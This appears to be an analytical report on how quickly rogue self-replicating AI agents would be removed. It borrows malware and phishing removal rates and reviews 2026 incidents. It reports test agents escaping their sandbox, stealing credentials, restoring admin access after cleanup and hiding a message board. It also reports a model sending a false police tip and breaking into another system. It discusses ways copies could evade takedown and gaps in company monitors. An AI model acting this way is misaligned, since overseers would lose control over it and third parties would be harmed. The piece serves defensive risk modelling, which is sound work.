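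When no good estimate exists, a modeller can still show how much the result depends on the assumption. EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability* models competition between cooperative and uncooperative AI systems. Its central estimate gives neither group an advantage in spreading, and the analysis samples wide ranges in both directions. On the central path, about 25% of AI labour becomes uncooperative, but EleutherAI reports that small changes can lead to a full takeover. Because the model's unit is a share of labour, it could not use a removal rate for machines or accounts directly.

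### Comparing the models

None of the models of agents and copies has a loss rate that changes with the age of a copy or compromise. This matters for Crawley and Tanaka's threshold, where the population is constant and the loss rate has to match the mean lifetime. For the earlier mixture of one-day and 100-day hosts, with day-long attempts and κ = 1, matching the mean gives a μ of about 0.09, and the 16 agents in the example are already enough for growth. Fitting a constant rate to the median lifetime instead gives a μ of 0.58 and a threshold in the tens of billions of agents.

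| Model | Unit counted | Time step | Source of the loss value | Variation with age or population size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawley and Tanaka | active AI system | one attempt to add members, length not fixed | illustrative ratio μ/κ | none; dependence on size suggested as an extension |
| Zhang and colleagues | compromised agent | interaction cycle, length not fixed | assumed 5%, with 50% as an alternative | none |
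| Wu and colleagues | agent session | continuous time | no value given | none; can differ between AI models |
| Matsuoka | compromised agent in one of two classes | one active lifetime | assumed, within the count of new compromises | none; differs between classes |
| Takashita | running agent | generation | no separate loss rate | none; a cap can limit total starts |
| Cadotte | unauthorised copy | generation | assumed, within the number of successors | none in the basic model |
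| *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* | AI-generated text | month | detector accuracy times platform coverage | none |

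## Which measured rates apply to AI replicators

None of the agent models has a measured loss value, so a modeller who wants one has to take it from data on older malware and malicious sites. Which data fit depends on where the copies run. Crawley and Tanaka describe three ways agents could start more agents: running them on stolen API keys (codes that give a program access to a paid service), breaking into other people's computers and installing a freely downloadable model, or moving their own weights to outside servers. In each case, a different party can end the copy.

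### Four places a copy could run

On a rented server, the provider can end a copy by closing the account. The nearest measured removal rates are 0.44 to 0.61 per day for phishing sites and 0.06 to 0.08 per day for sites that distribute malware. These rates could be too high for a copy, because banks and security companies search for malicious sites, while outsiders would see nothing to report on a server that runs a model in private. Many phishing sites also went offline only because their domain name stopped working, and a copy doesn't need a domain name. The rates could also be too low, because a copy stops when nobody pays for its server. If a suitable server costs $2 an hour, a copy with $500 can run for about ten days at most, even if the provider never takes action.

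On a hijacked server, the owner or hosting company has to find and delete the copy. Hijacked websites became clean at a rate of 0.013 to 0.060 per day, depending on how old the infection was and whether anyone had reported it. Patching rates don't count as removal rates here, because a patch doesn't remove a copy already installed. Adding the 2025 patching rate of 0.037 per day to a cleanup rate of 0.023 would make removal look 2.6 times as fast as it is.

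The website rates could be too high for AI replicators because most of those sites attacked or misled their visitors, and Google or a volunteer had already noticed them. A copy that only uses the processor does neither, so outsiders may be less likely to notice it. The rates could also be too low, because a hacked web page uses almost none of its owner's computing power, while a large model would occupy an expensive processor that the owner presumably bought to use.

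Removal rates for home devices vary much more widely, from 0.0013 per day for Conficker to 0.18 per day for Mirai under quarantine. The upper figure is probably too high, because a restart removes Mirai. An AI replicator would keep its weights in permanent storage and could restart itself, so the 0.0084 per day measured for QSnatch is a better guide. The lower figure is probably too low, because running a capable model would make a home computer hot, noisy and slow, which would give its owner more reason to investigate than a dormant worm would.

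For stolen accounts and keys, the owner or issuer has to notice the theft and revoke access. None of the field studies above followed stolen keys, so the range in the table is an assumption. The fast end corresponds to a spending alert that reveals the theft within a day on average, and the slow end to a key that works until an annual renewal. The removal rate is higher than this range for temporary credentials that expire within hours. It could be lower than the range for a key that never expires and whose theft adds little to a large company's bill.

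| Where the copy runs | Removal process | Rate per day | Mean lifetime | Lost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented server | takedown by the provider | 0.06–0.6 | 2–17 days | 6–45% |
| Hijacked server | cleanup by the owner or host | 0.013–0.06 | 17–77 days | 1.3–6% |
| Home device | cleanup, quarantine or retirement | 0.0013–0.18 | 6 days–2 years | 0.13–16% |
| Stolen account or key | revocation | 0.003–1 (assumed) | 1 day–1 year | 0.3–63% |

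### Miners and stolen credentials

Cryptojacking, the theft of computing power to mine cryptocurrency, is probably the closest precedent. Crawley and Tanaka cite it as one but don't say how long miners run before somebody removes them. A miner, like a copy, uses the owner's processor and electricity and works best unnoticed. But it can run on almost any machine and can slow itself down to avoid notice, whereas a model needs a processor with enough memory. Miners might therefore outlast copies on the same servers.

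Anyone who finds a figure for how long cryptominers stay on servers should check whether it accounts for miners that nobody discovered, and whether it covers one miner or the attacker's whole period of access to the server.

Agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. On 10 July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they gave write access and shared them with other agents. By 16 July, Hugging Face had revoked the credentials it knew to be affected, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Those credentials therefore lasted at most six days after the agents shared them. They had already been public for some time, and OpenAI does not say when the exposure began.

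Agents stole a signing key for a software server inside OpenAI on 13 July, and it still worked six days later, when agents in a separate test found it among leftover files and used it to make themselves administrators again. One of these companies was already investigating an intrusion and the other was about to, so revocation is probably slower where nobody suspects an intrusion.

### What a copy must do to hold its numbers

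A population of copies holds steady if each copy produces, on average, one lasting successor before it is lost. A successor is lasting if it starts running and then faces the same risk of removal, so an installation that crashes in its first hour doesn't count. A copy has 54 hours on average to do this if its mean lifetime matches a phishing site's, or 111 weeks if it matches Conficker's. If the removal rate is constant, a population loses 36% of its copies a day at the phishing rate and 0.13% at Conficker's. If 1,000 copies stopped reproducing, probably none would remain after 30 days at the phishing rate, while about 960 would remain at Conficker's.

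Suppose a copy needs a week to produce each lasting successor. Its reproduction number is then its mean lifetime in weeks:

| Borrowed rate | Mean lifetime | Lost per day | R at one successor a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites | 54 hours | 36% | 0.32 |
| Malware-distribution sites | 14 days | 6.8% | 2.0 |
| Hijacked websites, first two weeks | 43 days | 2.3% | 6.2 |
| QSnatch storage devices | 119 days | 0.84% | 17 |
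| Conficker, median country | 111 weeks | 0.13% | 111 |

The same replicator dies out in the first row and grows in all the others. The Conficker row also assumes that the worm had stopped spreading when its numbers fell. If it was still spreading and infections lasted only 11 weeks, R would be 11.

A week per successor is only an example. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model copied itself through a chain of three servers in 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. At that pace a copy could make 60 attempts in 54 hours, and the population would stay constant if one in 60 succeeded. But the experimenters made each target easy to find and gave it a single simple flaw, no defences and a suitable processor. On the open internet, a copy could spend most of its time searching for such machines. They would also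 become scarcer as copies occupied them. Crawley and Tanaka leave out this effect by keeping the number of additions per success constant.

### Hardware that somebody pays for

Conficker and QSnatch have the slowest removal rates, and they infected old PCs and storage devices that could not run a capable model. The models in Air and colleagues' experiments needed one or two data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each (one A100 or two H100s). Few people own such hardware. Most of it is in data centres, where providers charge for its use and keep records, which is a good reason to expect faster removal than for Conficker.

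However, the hardware requirement is falling. In the same experiments, a newer model on a single A100 produced a working copy in 33% of the runs it did not refuse, compared with 19% for a larger model on two H100s. Each such improvement adds possible hosts, and these are cheaper machines that their owners may watch less closely.

A replicator could also keep only its control program on a cheap machine and query a commercial model through a stolen API key. It stops if it loses either the machine or the key, so the two removal rates add. With the control program on a storage device (0.0084 per day) and a key that lasts ten days on average (0.1 per day), the total is 0.108 per day, and the slow cleanup of the device hardly matters. If the replicator has spare keys, losing one only interrupts it, and the device's slow cleanup rate matters again.

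Billing and monitoring also have gaps. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, placed the researcher David Rein inside Anthropic for three weeks to plan a rogue deployment as a misaligned Claude might. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Rein found that some routine cloud jobs fell outside the monitoring system and could supply enough computing power for about one copy of a frontier model. Anthropic has been closing such gaps as people find them. Ordinary cloud customers probably have similar gaps, since they existed even at a company that was looking for rogue AI.

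### Slow hosts and moving copies

Copies may be spread unevenly across hosts. If 90% of them run on rented servers for 54 hours on average and 10% on hijacked servers for 43 days, the mean lifetime is 6.4 days, nearly three times that on rented servers alone. If half of them run on hijacked servers, the mean is 23 days. The number of successors a copy needs to produce falls from 0.44 per day with rented servers only to 0.16 with 10% on hijacked servers and 0.04 with half.

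An agent that could tell slow hosts from fast ones in advance would gain the most. Available evidence suggests that models were bad at a similar judgement in early 2026. Rein wrote down 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for evading Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models scored close to chance at telling them apart. The test covered monitoring inside one company, so it is only weak evidence about hosting providers. Even if an agent can't tell hosts apart, its copies accumulate on slow hosts because those on fast hosts disappear first.

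A copy might also move to a new host before defenders clear its current one. If it escapes in a share e of cases, its loss rate is (1 − e)γ, where γ is the rate at which defenders clear hosts. At the phishing rate of 0.44 per day, a copy that escapes nine times in ten is lost at a rate of 0.044 per day and lasts 23 days on average. The July intruders did something similar. Hugging Face describes a swarm of short-lived sandboxes whose command channel moved by itself between public services, so closing any single sandbox would have achieved little.

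But moving also creates evidence. Each move needs a working account, a data transfer and some contact between the old copy and the new one, and any of these can appear in a log. A large model's weights take up many gigabytes, so it leaves a bigger trace than a worm. The escape share e would probably fall once defenders knew what to look for, although no experiment has yet measured it.

### How hard defenders would try

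Conficker may have lasted partly because internet providers had little reason to spend money on removing a dormant worm. Governments and companies would presumably give far more attention to a known rogue AI, and its removal rate could be well above any recorded for malware. Authorities used court orders to remotely remove PlugX from thousands of American computers within months, which gives some idea of what they can do.

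That effort starts only when somebody recognises the problem. If recognition takes 55 days and removal takes one more, the mean lifetime is 56 days and the removal rate is 0.018 per day. Making removal ten times as fast raises the rate by less than 2%, while halving the time to recognition nearly doubles it. A modeller who expects an intense response should therefore raise the rate only for copies that defenders have recognised, and keep a slower rate for the rest.

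Defenders also need the power to act on the system where the copy is. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes environments that one organisation governs, environments that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. An organisation can stop every agent itself in an environment it governs, but in an open one most of the available controls are outside its reach. The July incident crossed these boundaries within days. OpenAI could shut down the agents, but Hugging Face had to revoke its own credentials and rebuild its own servers.

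### Many copies behind one switch

A constant removal rate assumes that copies are lost independently, but copies that share an account, a provider or a commercial model can all disappear together. Suppose 20 copies no longer reproduce and the average removal rate is 0.05 per day. If removals are independent, the last copy disappears after 72 days on average. If all 20 run on one account and the provider closes it at the same rate, they are all gone after 20 days on average. Because γ is the same in both cases, a model that tracks only the average number of copies gives the same result for both.

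Shared dependence is therefore a serious weakness for a small population. It matters less for copies that store their own weights and run on separate machines, because defenders then have to disable every copy, as Air and colleagues point out. If a mass removal eliminates 99% of a population that doubles every ten days, the population returns to its old size in 66 days. Like remote malware removal, such an event is better modeled as a one-time drop in the population than as a permanent increase in γ.

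Even an organisation that controls all the machines can miss some. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down every workload that used the family of research models behind the intrusion. They later found another version of the model still running with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July.

### Defenders with AI

AI could make removal faster than the historical rates suggest. At Hugging Face, an AI-assisted system that sorts security alerts first flagged the attack, and AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The team had first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the attack commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the team switched to an open-weight model on its own servers.

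AI can also act before a human sees the alert. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The lifetime of a rogue agent would be close to zero if the classifier detected its behaviour.

These tools protect the organisations that have them, and the slowest hosts are probably elsewhere. In the earlier example with 10% of copies on hijacked servers, halving the lifetime on the rented servers would lower the overall mean lifetime by only 16%, while halving the lifetime on the hijacked servers would lower it by 34%. AI can also help the intruder, as when the July agents found new flaws after OpenAI had closed the old ones. No before-and-after measurement yet justifies multiplying an old removal rate by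 some factor for AI.

### How long the July incident lasted

The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident is the best-documented removal of uncontrolled AI agents. Its duration depends on the starting point. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report give these dates:

| Possible start | Date in 2026 | Time until mass removal on 20 July | Rate per day if treated as one lifetime |
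|---|---|---|---|
| First message from one agent to others | 12 May | 69 days | 0.014 |
| Internet access through a flaw in the software server | 26 May | 55 days | 0.018 |
| Administrator access to that server | 26 June | 24 days | 0.042 |
| Internet access regained after a cleanup | 8 July | 12 days | 0.083 |
| Alert that led to the shutdown | 19 July | about a day | about 1 |

OpenAI needed only hours to respond once it treated the matter as urgent. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that served as a message board. Nearly all the delay came earlier. An internal team had noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced the activity to a test, but advised that the test did not need to stop.

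OpenAI's first cleanup failed in the same way as rebooting an unpatched server. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity caused an outage, OpenAI took the affected software server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It blocked the known flaws and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet and built a new message board. An estimate of the removal rate should therefore either count the July cleanup as a removal followed by reinfection or treat the whole period as one long occupation.

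The intrusion at Hugging Face was shorter, lasting about two and a half days by the company's estimate. That is close to the 54-hour mean for phishing sites, but the agreement is probably a coincidence. The intruders carried out some 17,600 recorded actions against a company with active monitoring, and a quiet copy would give defenders much less to notice. Expulsion from Hugging Face also did not end the agents' activity, which continued at OpenAI until 20 July.

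One event can't determine a removal rate. If the rate is constant, a single lifetime of 12 days could plausibly come from any rate between 0.002 and 0.3 per day, which covers most of the ranges for servers and home devices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes between 7 and 13 July. The number of agents doesn't narrow this range, because a few decisions at one company ended the activity, much as four hosting companies produced most of the early decline in Heartbleed.

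The agents also depended on OpenAI, which had started them for its tests on its own hardware and could switch the tests off. They were trying to get better test results, not to survive. The incident is therefore better evidence of how long a company can overlook such activity than of how long a replicator would last against people trying to remove it.

### Delays at Anthropic

During an automated test on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip about an unsolved killing through a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 or 8 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

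Those 72 days don't give a removal rate of 0.014 per day, because they measure how long a past action went unnoticed, not how long an agent kept running. The action was also small, and the police system marked it as spam. Running copies use electricity and computing power every day, which gives defenders repeated chances to find them.

Another Anthropic case took even longer to become public, at about eight months. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system during a security test, and Anthropic disclosed this in September. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the company had scanned roughly 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents, but had missed a separate batch that contained the fourth. Anthropic may have discovered the break-in before disclosing it, so eight months is an upper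 limit on the time to discovery.

Both cases show that a company can have a complete record of what its agents did and still take months to notice an incident. There may be no such record for a copy on somebody else's server. Bot Mutiny reports that by the time Anthropic disclosed its cases in October, it had built tools that blocked all the cases it described. The company tested the tools on incidents it already knew about, so the result does not show how many unfamiliar ones they would miss.

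### What METR found inside AI companies

METR examined the question more directly in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it studied whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start and sustain a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could plausibly start a small one, but they could not hide a sizeable one from an active investigation or make it withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down.

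The finding supports a high removal rate once a company that controls its own machines has recognised the threat. It gives no rate for the period before an investigation begins. The closest available figure is Rein's estimate that a rogue Claude doing anything substantial at Anthropic would be caught within a few days, or weeks at most. If the mean time to detection is 3 to 21 days, the rate is 0.05 to 0.33 per day, similar to the range for rented servers. The estimate is one expert's judgement about one company, and Rein also found that simple tricks could defeat some of Anthropic's monitors.

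METR expected robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, and the models it tested are now nine months old. The July incident is consistent with METR's conclusion, since the shutdown worked once OpenAI prioritized it. However, those agents were not trying to withstand a shutdown. The participating companies could redact information or leave the exercise without public notice, though METR stands by its conclusions.

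METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026. Such an exercise could measure a removal rate if red teams started authorised test deployments and recorded how long each one ran, including any that nobody found. If there were 20 deployments, and all were eventually caught and removed at a constant rate, the true rate would plausibly lie between 0.6 and 1.5 times the estimate.
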